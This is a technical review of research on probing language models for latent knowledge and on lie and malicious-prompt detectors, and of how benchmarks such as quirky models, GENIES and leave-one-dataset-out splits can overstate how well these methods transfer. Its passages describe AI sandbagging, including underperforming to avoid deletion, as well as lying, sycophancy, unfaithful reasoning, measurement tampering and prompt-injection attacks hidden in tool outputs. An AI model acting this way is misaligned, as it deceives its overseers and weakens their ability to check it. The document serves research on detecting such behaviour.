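The random-weight probes that Mallen and colleagues use as a baseline may pick up truth in these models, even though a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions would normally be unrelated to it. The models have had extra training on questions with only two possible answers, so the difference between "true" and "false" may account for much of the variation in their activations. This is especially so in contrast pairs, where the experimenter subtracts the activations for one answer from those for the other and most of the unrelated content cancels out.

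In the extreme case, the activations vary along only one direction. Almost any random set of weights then gives scores that rise or fall with position along that direction, so the ranking is either perfect or exactly reversed. A few labels from the source are enough to tell which. A random probe could therefore look excellent without any fitting.

The random-probe baseline shows how much of a result comes from the activations and how much from the method that found the direction. If random probes average 0.75 on a target and a new method scores 0.78, the method has added little, even though 0.78 is well above the chance level of 0.5.

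### What transferred

The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap from Alice's contexts to Bob's, and 75% when the questions in Bob's contexts were also harder than those in the training data. The probe usually recovered the model's latent knowledge even when the model was about to output something else. Difficulty seems to account for part of the loss, but the 14-point difference does not measure its effect exactly, because restricting the test to hard questions can change the floor and ceiling as well as the probe's score.

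The performance of unsupervised methods such as CCS collapsed when Mallen and colleagues trained them on all the data, including the target, Bob's hard questions. These methods need no labels, so they can be trained on the target directly, which one might expect to give them an advantage.

Mixing the contexts probably explains much of this. CCS looks for a feature that gives opposite values to the two versions of a question. Truth has this property, but so does the answer that the model is about to give, and in mixed data the two no longer coincide. An experiment in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* shows how easily CCS can find a different feature. The experiment gave Mistral-7B questions about the sentiment of film reviews, each with a randomly chosen opinion from an expert named Alice. With these opinions in the prompt, most CCS probes fell to chance accuracy on the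 real sentiment. Normalising the activations within clusters of similar examples raised the average accuracy.

Supervised probes partly avoid the problem because the labels in Alice's contexts rule out many features, including Bob's rule. The labels do not rule out the model's upcoming output, so the 75% result suggests that truth was easier to find than the output in the layers Mallen and colleagues chose.

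Prompt wording may also matter. With a single template, the probe always reads the same position in the same kind of sentence, while a mixture of templates also requires it to work across different wordings. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used varied paraphrases when it tested a new method on the quirky models. The method's best settings had an average AUROC of only 0.648 from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones. The test put the same wrapper around every paraphrase and averaged over all layers, including poor ones, so the low figure can't be attributed to the varied wording alone.

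### A related design: measurement tampering

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, simulated the latent-knowledge problem without using a name to switch the model's behaviour. Each example in their datasets has several measurements meant to show whether an outcome occurred. They train a model to predict the measurements, and the task is to work out from the model when the measurements are positive but the outcome did not occur.

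One of the four datasets puts Christiano and colleagues' diamond scenario into Python code. A vault is a list containing a diamond object, and a "robber" and a "protector" each run commands that may change it. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and its printed description. Some commands replace the diamond with an equally hard rock or rewrite the function that reports the shine. A second dataset contains programs and their test results. For example, a function that should add its two inputs but returns twice the first input passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. The third uses stories about an AI system that has to meet a profit target, and the fourth uses texts that GPT-4 has revised according to a list of conditions.

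Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and a wider untrusted part, where they sometimes don't. For the programs, the trusted part consists of functions of at most four lines. A detector can learn from the trusted examples and from the measurements in the untrusted part, but not from the true labels there. It can fit the trusted data perfectly either by predicting the outcome or by predicting whether all the measurements will be positive.

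Roger and colleagues score detectors only on examples where every measurement is positive. The AUROC measures how well a detector separates real positives, where the outcome occurred, from fake positives, where it did not. This serves the same purpose as restricting the quirky benchmark to examples where Alice and Bob disagree, since a detector can't raise its score on cases where the measurements already reveal the outcome.

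The results varied widely between datasets. On the diamond code, four techniques beat the simple baselines, though the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on the true labels. On the stories, the most successful technique trained a probe to separate trusted examples from examples whose measurements contradict each other. Such contradictions suggest that someone tampered with some measurements and missed others. The probe was then used to detect the same signs of tampering in examples whose measurements all agree. On the programs, no technique beat the simplest baselines.

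On the stories, probes fitted to the trusted examples had AUROCs well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake positives above real ones. A similar method worked on the quirky models, where supervised probes were trained on trusted data and then applied to untrusted data. The two experiments differ in their models, tasks and training, but the contrast is a reason not to treat 75% as a typical recovery rate for supervised probes.

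Probe failures on the programs are less informative because the model may not have known which programs were correct, in which case no probe could have recovered the answer. The AUROC of the model's predictions for individual test results was only 0.77, and even a probe trained on the true labels performed poorly. With a quirky model, an experimenter can check directly whether the model knows the answer by putting "Alice" in the prompt and seeing whether it gets the same question right.

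### Is a keyword quirk too easy?

A model that has learned to make a particular error whenever it sees "Bob" may be an easy case for probes. The extra training could add a small switch near the end of the network and leave the rest unchanged. It also rewards the model for answering Alice's questions correctly, including hard ones, which helps preserve the knowledge that the probe is meant to detect. If a model became untruthful during ordinary training, that training would not reward it in the same way for keeping the truth available.

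In the addition dataset, the model more or less has to work out the correct sum before it can add one to the first digit, so finding the truth in Bob's contexts is not very surprising. But someone with a real misconception can reach a wrong answer without thinking of the right one.

Mallen and colleagues also tried anomaly detection, which provides some of the best evidence on how much the names matter. Their detector learns which activations are normal in Alice's contexts and flags those that differ. It identified untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95. But every normal example contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could succeed by detecting that "Alice" was missing.

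Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like names that call for correct answers and 16 names that call for faulty ones. They trained detectors on easy examples with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on hard examples with 12 other names of each kind. They compared this task with the original using Mistral 7B and a standard distance measure. The extra names did not improve detection on any dataset except modular addition, and in many cases they made it much worse.

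Another result suggests that the detectors responded more to the context than to false answers. For the same model and distance measure, the average AUROC was 0.83 when the two characters would give the same answer and 0.79 when they would give different ones. A detector of false answers should do better when the characters disagree, because a Bob-like character's answer is false only in those cases. However, the detectors were meant to flag when the model used a faulty rule, and it may use that rule even when its answer happens to be right.

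This criticism applies more to the anomaly detector's 0.95 than to the truth probe's 75%. The detector has to identify Bob's examples, and the name is enough to do that. The probe has to rank true statements above false ones on Bob's hard questions, and recognising the name does not help because "Bob" appears in all of them. The other objection, that the quirk leaves the model's knowledge unusually intact, still applies to the probe.

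Detectors also do poorly on parts of the benchmark. Johnston and colleagues tried a detector based on the contrast between common misconceptions and correct statements, modelled on probes that had detected "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. It averaged 0.64 on Mistral, much worse than the original probes had done on sleeper agents. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average across detectors was at least 0.89 for each of the five arithmetic datasets but only 0.53 for sentiment, even though the model had learned to treat the two groups of names differently on that dataset.

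They also found that splitting questions by difficulty can change other properties of the data. In their version of the science dataset, over 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". Any detector trained on the easy questions would therefore flag the hard ones as anomalous for a reason unrelated to Bob. The Population dataset had a similar problem. Anyone building a benchmark to isolate two shifts therefore has to check that the split hasn't introduced a third.

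The quirky design is useful because the experimenter knows both the true answer and the wrong answer the model will give, and can confirm that the model is able to give the right one. Johnston and colleagues tested this by showing a model each question with both kinds of name and comparing how well it predicted each character's answers. Some models had not learned the quirk, which would otherwise have looked like a failure of the detectors. Establishing what a model knows is much harder when its untruthfulness arises naturally, which is why later model organisms come with separate checks on belief.

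For these reasons, failure on a quirky model is more informative than success. Success shows only that a method meets a minimum requirement. But if a method can't recover the truth when that truth is demonstrably represented in the model, and when training has helped to keep it there, the method is unlikely to work in a harder case.

### Later uses and replacements

EleutherAI used the benchmark as such a filter. Its new method, VINC-S, extended the idea behind CCS by also training the probe to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same statement, and by using labels where available. VINC-S averaged 0.648 at best, only slightly above the 0.63 for plain difference in means and the 0.611 for an earlier unsupervised method. EleutherAI concluded that the additions brought no convincing improvement.

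Its write-up describes a further weakness of the benchmark. The extra training teaches a quirky model to produce an answer at the end of the prompt, but methods that use contrast pairs add the answer to the prompt and read the activations there, at a position the extra training never covered. The same concern would apply to any probe that reads the activations of an added answer, so these probes face a small, unintended distribution shift.

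Later papers still draw on the quirky models but do not always run the transfer test. *MechELK* (2026) uses them as one of three benchmarks for a method based on newer interpretability tools, and measures how often the method produces the right answer. This is a reasonable test of elicitation, but unlike the original metric, it does not show whether a probe fitted to easy, truthful cases works on hard, untruthful ones. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites the quirky-model result as evidence that models retain correct answers, but instead trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows.

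Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) changed what the model hides. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, they trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word appears in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model has to infer it, and an investigator cannot find it by searching the text. Both ordinary questioning and tools that read the activations recovered the word. This setup has no keyword like the one that made Bob easy to spot, but it also doesn't test the two shifts, because the investigator is looking for a single word and has no labelled source data from which a probe could transfer.

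## GENIES: a benchmark of paired distribution shifts

While the quirky models closely imitate one situation, *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) collects dozens of loose imitations. Its largest model, LLaMA-30B, is weak by today's standards, but the paper is still the clearest explanation of why results on artificial shifts might be informative about real ones.

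### The argument from analogy

Developers may one day want a model to judge work that people can't grade, such as a plan for a major advance in AI safety research. They could train it only on instructions people can grade, such as a request for a healthy grocery list, and hope that its judgement generalises. Nobody could measure this directly, because people can't grade the harder work. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring generalisation on similar shifts where people can check the target tasks. A training technique that helps a model generalise from simple maths to university problems is more likely to help it generalise further. They compare this to aerospace engineers testing parts in wind tunnels before a flight.

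The argument depends on at least three assumptions. Success must depend mostly on the technique rather than the particular source and target. Anything that would make a technique fail on the uncheckable target must also be present in some of the test shifts. Results on today's models must also hold for more capable ones.

Some evidence supports the last assumption. Across the 69 shifts, the accuracies of fine-tuned LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B models correlated at 0.90 and 0.95 with those of LLaMA-30B. But these models are all within a factor of ten in size, so the result is only weak evidence about much larger ones.

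The assumption about shared causes of failure is harder to support. Wind tunnels work because engineers know from fluid dynamics which quantities have to match between the model and the aircraft. No comparable theory explains how language models generalise, so researchers have to judge whether two shifts are alike. Every shift in the benchmark also differs from the cases it stands in for, because people can grade all the targets. A model could therefore succeed throughout by predicting what a well-informed person would conclude. Such a model would be the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues worried about. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest adding tasks at which models already outperform people, such as predicting the next word of a text.

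*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) uses weak models to supervise stronger ones as an analogy for people supervising superhuman systems. It describes two limitations of this analogy. First, future models will probably be much better at imitating human errors than its strong models were at imitating weak models' errors. Second, the abilities that matter may never have appeared in the models' training text, which could make them harder to elicit. The second limitation also applies to GENIES, since many of its tasks, such as cooking and history questions, are common on the internet.

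A good analogy, then, shares the reason a technique might fail, not just surface features. A collection of analogies should also vary in every other respect, so that a technique can't do well by exploiting an incidental similarity.

### Extreme shifts and concept-separating shifts

Each of the 69 shifts pairs a source dataset with a target dataset. They fall into eight categories:

| Category | Type | Example of source → target |
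|---|---|---|
| Skill | Extreme | Python programming → US history |
| Quality | Extreme | Choosing between poor responses → choosing between good ones |
| Difficulty | Extreme | Easy maths → hard maths |
| Similarity to pretraining text | Extreme | Normal Python → Python with altered syntax |
| Encoding | Extreme | General instructions → instructions to be answered in Spanish |
| Context | Extreme | Maths questions → writing a fictional character who is good at maths |
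| Unwanted personas | Concept-separating | General instructions → prompts that offer a reward for disobeying |
| Spurious cues | Concept-separating | Better response is shorter → better response is longer |

The extreme shifts change the task greatly without targeting any particular error. The concept-separating shifts, which Clymer and colleagues call "probing" shifts (the name is unrelated to truth probes), test whether a model confuses the intended concept with another that usually accompanies it. For example, the response that follows an instruction is usually also what a helpful person would write online. But suppose a prompt asks for an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, while mentioning that an answer in capitals would earn $100. A person might well write "DOG", so a model that judges responses by what a person would write gets this example wrong. Other datasets in the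 group test for sycophancy, common misconceptions and the mistakes people make on trick questions.

ChatGPT generated all the text in about a third of the datasets. About half mix generated and existing text, and in most of these ChatGPT wrote only the worse responses. An undergraduate who checked samples from seven datasets agreed with 94% of the labels on average. Agreement was only 61% on a dataset where the task is to pick which of two Reddit comments received more upvotes. Of the 21 programming examples checked, three had problems, including one with comments that showed where the bugs were.

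### What the benchmark tests, and under what rules

GENIES tests reward models, which score how well a response follows an instruction. Clymer and colleagues replaced the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a single score, then trained the model to give the better of two responses a higher score. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Since both responses answer the same instruction, an offset that affects their scores equally cancels out. GENIES therefore can't detect the threshold problems that arise when a probe judges one statement at a time.

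GENIES compares seven methods. The standard one is LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. Others read the model's activations, which makes the benchmark relevant to truth probes. For instance, mass mean shift uses source data to choose 48 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and applies a difference-in-means probe to their outputs. The benchmark also includes CCS, using contrast pairs in which a question about whether the responder followed the instruction is answered "Yes" or "No".

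A method may train only on source data and must process target examples one at a time, so it cannot cluster the target data. Clymer and colleagues sensibly justify this restriction by noting that their datasets pair clearly good responses with clearly bad ones, and real data will not separate so neatly. The rule would also exclude subtracting the target dataset's average activation, which Marks and Tegmark do. It makes the test stricter than some real uses, where a user may well have plenty of unlabelled target text.

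The rules also restrict generating or altering training examples. If a method could generate examples with long, good responses, the shift from short to long would disappear.

### Elicitation and differential elicitation

The two main metrics use three accuracies on the target. *S* is the accuracy of the model trained on the source. *Z* is the accuracy of a zero-shot baseline, which needs no training and picks whichever response the language model finds more likely per token. *T* is the "target-tuned capability", an estimate of the best the model could do. Then

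elicitation = S / T

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

If S = 0.60, Z = 0.50 and T = 0.90, elicitation is 0.60/0.90, or about 67%, and differential elicitation is 0.10/0.90, or about 11%. In this example, training adds little to what the model's likelihood estimates already provided. Dividing 0.10 by T − Z instead would give 25%, and the formula would have the same form as PGR.

Clymer and colleagues interpret elicitation as the share of examples a model gets right among those it can get right. But elicitation, like recovered accuracy, includes lucky guesses, so a coin flip scores 56% when T = 0.90.

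On many concept-separating shifts, a method can earn a high differential elicitation just by losing the baseline's tendency to pick the wrong answer, without gaining any ability to find the right one. The likelier response is usually wrong on these shifts, so *Z* is far below 0.5. If *Z* = 0.20 and *T* = 0.95, a coin flip has a differential elicitation of 0.30/0.95, or 32%.

To estimate *T*, Clymer and colleagues train the model on up to 650 examples like those in the target and take the best accuracy that any of the methods reaches. This would overestimate *T* for some targets. In the sycophancy datasets, for example, the correct answer always goes with particular prompts, so a model could learn to recognise the prompt without judging the response. For such datasets, they built "reference" versions without those cues and measured *T* on them.

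Cleaning doesn't help when the extra training teaches the model a new skill. Even LLaMA-7B reached 99% on puzzles about ranking materials by density after fine-tuning on them, which suggests that it had learned a procedure for solving them. A method that only elicits knowledge the model already has could never match that 99% ceiling.

### Strong transfer that partly disappears

LoRA's elicitation averaged 85% over the extreme shifts. In one of them, LLaMA-30B was tuned with LoRA on Python problems and was then 84% accurate on US history. But differential elicitation averaged only 7%, so choosing the likelier response would have scored about 78%.

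On the concept-separating shifts, LoRA's elicitation averaged 53%, about chance. The reward models often scored disobedient responses higher when the prompt offered a reward for disobeying, and correct answers higher when the instruction was to give incorrect ones. Even models that transferred well to other shifts could fail on these. The model trained on Python, for example, scored 59% on TruthfulQA and 42% on science questions that ask for a wrong answer. Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but, on average, no better on the concept-separating ones.

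One explanation is that the reward models were still relying on likelihood. Their accuracy on a target correlated with the baseline's at 0.7. They agreed with the baseline on 70% of target examples but were right on only 66%, so they predicted likelihood better than instruction-following. Clymer and colleagues doubt that the models had learned likelihood as a shortcut, because models trained on sources where the shortcut worked better were only slightly more prone to the baseline's mistakes. They suggest that features common in internet text, such as an agreeable manner, may be easier to learn, but they consider the evidence for this weak.

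The choice of source data can also have a large effect. A model trained on abstract pattern puzzles scored 94% on one of the sycophancy datasets, while a model trained with the same technique on a mixture of general instructions and exam questions scored only about 42% on the same dataset. This casts doubt on the assumption that results depend mostly on the technique. The model trained on puzzles did not do well on every target, though, and scored 13% on one set of trick questions.

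Including just six target examples among the 650 in the training mixture greatly raised the model's score on this sycophancy dataset. By contrast, a model trained on data where the better response was shorter kept preferring short responses even when a tenth of its training examples favoured long ones. In the sycophancy case, a few target examples were enough for the model to apply the right concept, but nobody could supply even six reliable labels for a target that people can't check.

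### The final 15

LLaMA-30B already came close to its ceiling on many of the 69 shifts. For the benchmark itself, Clymer and colleagues kept 15 diverse ones on which standard fine-tuning generalised badly. Nine are extreme and six are concept-separating. Mass mean shift came top with an average differential elicitation of 12%, compared with 4% for LoRA, −1% for random guessing and about 48% for a method that reached the ceiling everywhere. These are the scores on some of the targets:

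| Target | LoRA | Mass mean shift | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| History in a fictional setting | 0.26 | 0.25 | −0.22 |
| Better response is longer | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Choosing between good responses | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Instruction asks for a wrong answer | −0.09 | −0.08 | 0.36 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Reward for disobeying | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The scores in the other columns need to be compared with the right-hand column, which shows what guessing would score. When the better response is longer, mass mean shift scores 0.63, its best result by far, but guessing scores 0.52. The baseline and LoRA must have been wrong almost every time, while mass mean shift was right about 60% of the time. On instructions that ask for a wrong answer, mass mean shift scores −0.08. This is a severe inversion, although −0.08 is close to zero, because the method must have chosen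 the requested wrong answer only about one time in ten.

Mass mean shift was near or below chance on six of the 15. Four of those are concept-separating: TruthfulQA, requests for wrong answers, rewards for disobeying, and a dataset about the model's survival and influence. The other two are the Reddit upvotes, where even the human checker agreed with only 61% of the labels, and the choice between good responses.

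Clymer and colleagues describe CCS, which scored 4%, as competitive, but this seems too generous. On individual targets, CCS mostly scores close to guessing, and it averaged only 53% accuracy even without a distribution shift. It matches LoRA on the leaderboard largely because guessing does well where LoRA is systematically wrong.

Selecting difficult shifts leaves room to measure improvement, but the average does not estimate performance on a typical new shift. Because LoRA's failures guided the selection, the benchmark is also biased against LoRA. Mass mean shift leads LoRA by 8 percentage points on the curated 15 shifts, but by only 5 over all the concept-separating shifts, and the two tie at 7% over all the extreme shifts. Most of the 8-point lead comes from the shift from short to long responses.

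Researchers have studied this effect in other benchmarks. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 language models in turn to filter easy examples out of four datasets. Scores generally fell, but the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, and nearly every model dropped several places on the data it had filtered itself. The filters also tended to keep examples whose labels people disagreed about. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, started with an exam for Ukrainian judges and removed the questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often answer from the options alone. Given only the options for the remaining questions, Haiku scored 20%, below the 25% expected by chance, but GPT-5.6 still scored 52%.

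Both studies filtered individual examples, whereas GENIES selects whole datasets, so a few lucky or mislabelled examples should matter less. Luck is also easier to correct for than the bias against LoRA. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) checks for luck in model leaderboards by ranking models on a random half of the tasks and scoring the chosen ones on the other half. GENIES could select shifts using half of each target's examples and report results on the rest. That would not remove the bias against LoRA, because its weaknesses would be the same in both halves. Selecting shifts on which several different methods fail would probably reduce that bias.

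### Later tests of the same kind

GENIES seems to have had more influence as an argument than as a dataset. *Safety Cases* (2024), on how developers could justify the claim that an AI system is safe, cites it, but later evaluations have mostly used their own distribution shifts.

For reward models, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) separates changes of wording from changes of subject. It takes models trained on general chat and tests them on paraphrased and translated responses, then on maths and code. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) varies the strength of a sycophancy shift. At the worst setting, a standard reward model was 47% accurate, slightly below a random one's 49%. Varying the strength can show how large a shift a method tolerates, which testing a single source and target cannot.

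Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) wrote the closest successor to GENIES for truth probes, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested prompting methods and probes on data without some convenient features of earlier benchmarks, including the balanced, clear-cut pairs in GENIES. In one experiment, they added an irrelevant cue to maths solutions. A character's agreement with a solution cut most methods' accuracy by over 10 percentage points, while extra punctuation usually changed it by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2. They suggest that the loss of accuracy depends on how prominent the cue is to the model. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, almost every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual correctness.

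They also trained a probe on Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" comparisons and used it to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. Its AUROC was 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B version. Testing only the small model would have badly underestimated transfer in the larger one, despite the high correlations between model sizes in GENIES. On a mix of maths and political opinions, no method was clearly more confident about the maths, although the opinions have no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues conclude that no method was reliable on any of their challenges and that earlier evaluations were probably too optimistic.

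*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) finds that sycophancy datasets form two clusters, and that probes transfer well within each cluster but poorly between them. A probe could therefore pass a test on one sycophancy dataset and fail on another, which casts doubt on how much a single concept-separating shift can represent.

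## Holding out whole datasets or whole types of lie

Most of the tests so far fit a probe on one source. Someone building a detector for real use would more likely pool every labelled dataset they could find. Testing that detector requires keeping part of the pool out of training, and the score can depend heavily on which part is held out.

### Three ways to split a pool

A random split ignores which dataset each example comes from. In five-fold cross-validation, the experimenter shuffles all the examples, divides them into five parts called folds, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats until each fold has been the test set. Every dataset then contributes to both training and testing.

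A grouped split keeps related examples together. If a dataset has an honest answer and a lie for each question, the experimenter puts both in the training set or both in the test set, so that the probe can't succeed by memorizing the question. The groups can also be conversations or topics. But the training and test examples still come from the same datasets, which have their own wording, layout and ways of producing lies.

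Leaving out an entire dataset removes those marks of origin from training, unless another dataset shares them. Suppose a pool contains 100 role-play answers, 80 of them lies, and 100 trivia answers, 10 of them lies. A classifier that detects only which dataset an answer came from, and scores every role-play answer above every trivia answer, has an AUROC of about 0.85 on the pool, even though it can't tell a lie from an honest answer within either dataset. Neither a random split nor a split by question would reveal this failure, because both datasets appear in training and testing.

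Computing AUROC separately for each dataset would expose this classifier, which would score 0.5 on both, but not one that relies on a cue within a dataset, such as an instruction that appears only before the lies. In *Rift*, for example, Nyoma (2026) trained probes on lies about geography, science or history and tested each on the other two subjects, using a small Qwen model and 12 facts per subject. All six transfers had an AUROC of 1. But every lie followed a prompt that proposed a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. As Nyoma acknowledges, a probe that detected only the game would have scored just as well.

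A detector can also respond to which model wrote a text rather than whether the text is deceptive. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, tested detectors of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, that use numerical summaries of the text. The detectors caught 89% of cases when the test mixed text from different models, but only 2% when the deceptive and honest text came from the same model. They could also tell one model's honest answers from another's. Detectors of hallucinations, or invented facts, can have a similar weakness. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, traced most of the leading method's performance on a popular dataset to a spurious correlation in the data. All the methods they analysed performed close to chance on other data.

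### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A strict version of leave-one-dataset-out evaluation works as follows for *K* datasets:

1. Set aside one dataset, Dᵢ, and remove any near-copies of its examples from the others.
2. Choose the layer, fitting method and threshold using only the other *K* − 1 datasets.
3. Fit one probe on all of those datasets together.
4. Score every example in Dᵢ with that probe, and compute the metric on Dᵢ.
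5. Repeat until each dataset has had its turn, and report all *K* results as well as any average.

Researchers train a probe f₋ᵢ on every dataset except Dᵢ, then test it on Dᵢ to get the score Metric(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ). For a transfer matrix, they instead train each probe on one dataset and test it on the rest. Liu and colleagues' experiment with 41 training datasets was similar to the leave-one-out procedure, but it used the same test datasets throughout. Researchers can also use leave-one-out scores to choose between probes.

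The procedure needs *K* separate fits, which take little compute for linear probes but a lot if each fit means fine-tuning a language model. Dividing the datasets in half needs only one or two fits, but the detector then trains on less varied data, and the result depends on which datasets fall in which half.

### Detectors of malicious prompts

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much the choice of train-test split matters for detectors of malicious prompts, such as requests for help with a crime, attempts to get round a model's safety training, and hostile instructions hidden in an email that an AI agent reads. The detectors are linear probes on activations and are tested in the same way as lie detectors, though their labels describe what someone sent to the model rather than whether the model believes its own answer.

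Fomin pooled 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and merged two of the datasets, leaving 17 to hold out in turn. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.996 |
| Official test splits | 0.997 |
| Whole dataset left out | 0.912 |

The official test splits were no harder than cross-validation because they came from the same sources as the training data. When a whole dataset was left out of training, the probe ranked 8.8% of malicious–benign pairs in the wrong order, up from 0.4%.

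The loss varied greatly between datasets. Among the six with official test splits, accuracy at a fixed threshold fell by 1.2 percentage points on one (97.9% to 96.7%) and by 25.4 on another (94.5% to 69.1%). Some of that loss may come from score offsets.

Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so identifying the dataset reveals the label. A separate classifier identified an example's dataset 89% of the time from the same activations. This doesn't prove that the malicious-prompt probe relied on dataset identity. Single-class datasets also can't fully explain the gap, because Fomin found a weighted gap of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both classes.

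Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best predicted which dataset an example came from, but average accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points. Removing random directions had almost no effect. Removing the predictive directions raised accuracy by 21 points on one dataset and lowered it by 34 on another. Some directions seem to carry information about both the dataset and the malicious content, so removing them also removes useful information. Six other remedies, including reweighting examples, also failed to close the gap.

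The gap between cross-validation results and results on left-out datasets ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four models. The detection rate for one dataset of attacks hidden in tool outputs was 98.9% on Llama-3.1-8B and 0% on Qwen-3.5-2B. For this comparison, Fomin chose the layer in each model using accuracy on the left-out datasets. This breaks step 2 above, so the true gaps are probably slightly larger.

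#### More datasets, and the limits of one average

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, repeated the evaluation with 29 datasets and five kinds of probe, again on Llama-3.1-8B. Fomin worked on both papers, so this is not an independent replication. The linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.998 in cross-validation to 0.814 with a dataset left out. The best AUROC with a dataset left out was 0.918, from a probe that weights tokens by attention.

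Both lower figures are averages over only seven datasets. The other 22 each contain a single class, so they have no malicious–benign pairs to rank and AUROC cannot be computed. For those, David and colleagues could report only the share of examples the probe classified correctly at a fixed threshold.

| Probe | Average AUROC (7 datasets) | Pooled AUROC (7 datasets) | Accuracy (all 29) |
|---|---|---|---|
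| Linear, last token of the user's message | 0.814 | 0.796 | 77.5% |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.845 | 80.0% |
| Small neural network, all tokens | 0.844 | 0.747 | 79.8% |
| Attention-weighted, all tokens | 0.918 | 0.810 | 81.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.879 | 0.839 | 82.1% |

A different probe performs best in each column. The small neural network does almost 10 points worse in the second column than in the first, which suggests that it ranks prompts fairly well within a dataset but that its scores are not comparable between datasets.

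Accuracy depended much more on which dataset was left out than on which probe was used. The best and worst probes differed by less than 5 points in average accuracy, while the standard deviation across datasets was 25 to 30 points. All five probes wrongly flagged at least 97% of one set of harmless conversations involving software tools. The training pool included attacks on AI agents that use tools, so the probes may have treated tool-related text as a sign of an attack.

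Architecture still made a large difference on some datasets, but neither probe was consistently better. On another set of harmless tool requests, the linear probe was right 7% of the time and the attention-weighted probe 99.5%. On a set of attacks hidden in tool outputs, the linear probe caught all of them and the attention-weighted probe caught 56%. Either probe's average over datasets would therefore be a poor predictor of its performance on a new one.

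Single-class datasets can also bias a pooled AUROC. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, explain that holding out a positive example slightly lowers the share of positives in the training data, which leads many classifiers to give that example a lower score. Holding out a negative has the opposite effect. When they left out one example at a time from purely random data, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.23 instead of 0.5.

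With randomly chosen folds, this bias shrinks as the folds get larger, but leaving out a large single-class dataset can bring it back. In Fomin's pool, 47% of prompts are malicious. Leaving out 10,000 malicious prompts would reduce that share in training to about 41%, while leaving out 10,000 benign ones would raise it to about 52%. Both papers on malicious prompts give the two classes equal total weight in training, which should remove most of the effect. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) notes that averaging the AUROC of each fold also avoids the bias, but this works only for folds that contain both classes.

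### Holding out types of lie

The largest test of this kind for lies used a fine-tuned language model instead of a probe. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, built 12 settings that lead models to lie in their own words, and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. The main types are:

| Type of lie | How the setting produces it |
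|---|---|
| Factual | The model states a fact when asked neutrally, then denies it while acting as someone's publicist |
| Sandbagging | The model chooses a bad chess move after a warning that playing too well will lead to its deletion |
| Unfaithful reasoning | Earlier examples teach the model that starred answers are correct; it picks a wrong starred answer and justifies it without mentioning the star |
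| Role-play | As a drug company's spokesperson, the model blames a recall on packaging instead of contamination |
| Sycophancy | The model abandons its stated view to agree with the user |
| Self-sycophancy | The model judges a text differently when told that it wrote the text itself |

To label the examples, Hopkins and colleagues first asked the model a question neutrally to record its stated belief, then asked again under pressure. They marked an answer as a candidate lie if it contradicted that belief. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates with access to the correct answers and details of the setting. The review changed about 25% of the labels, and the researchers say they find even the revised labels hard to trust.

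The detectors were Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned to read a transcript and answer "Did you lie?" with a single letter. Each training set had about 5,000 examples, half of them lies. Training covered half the types of lie, and the other half appeared only in testing. During training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the trained types but levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75 on the held-out types.

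That was barely better than prompting a model without fine-tuning. Gemma-3-27B's AUROC with prompts alone ranged from 0.46 to 0.80, depending on the type of lie and the prompt's wording. Models did better when the prompt asked whether "the AI" in a transcript had lied than when it asked "Did you lie?". With simple prompts, the much larger Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99, which left too little room to measure any benefit from fine-tuning it. But some of these lies are easy to spot because, in one setting, the detector can read instructions that explicitly tell the model to lie.

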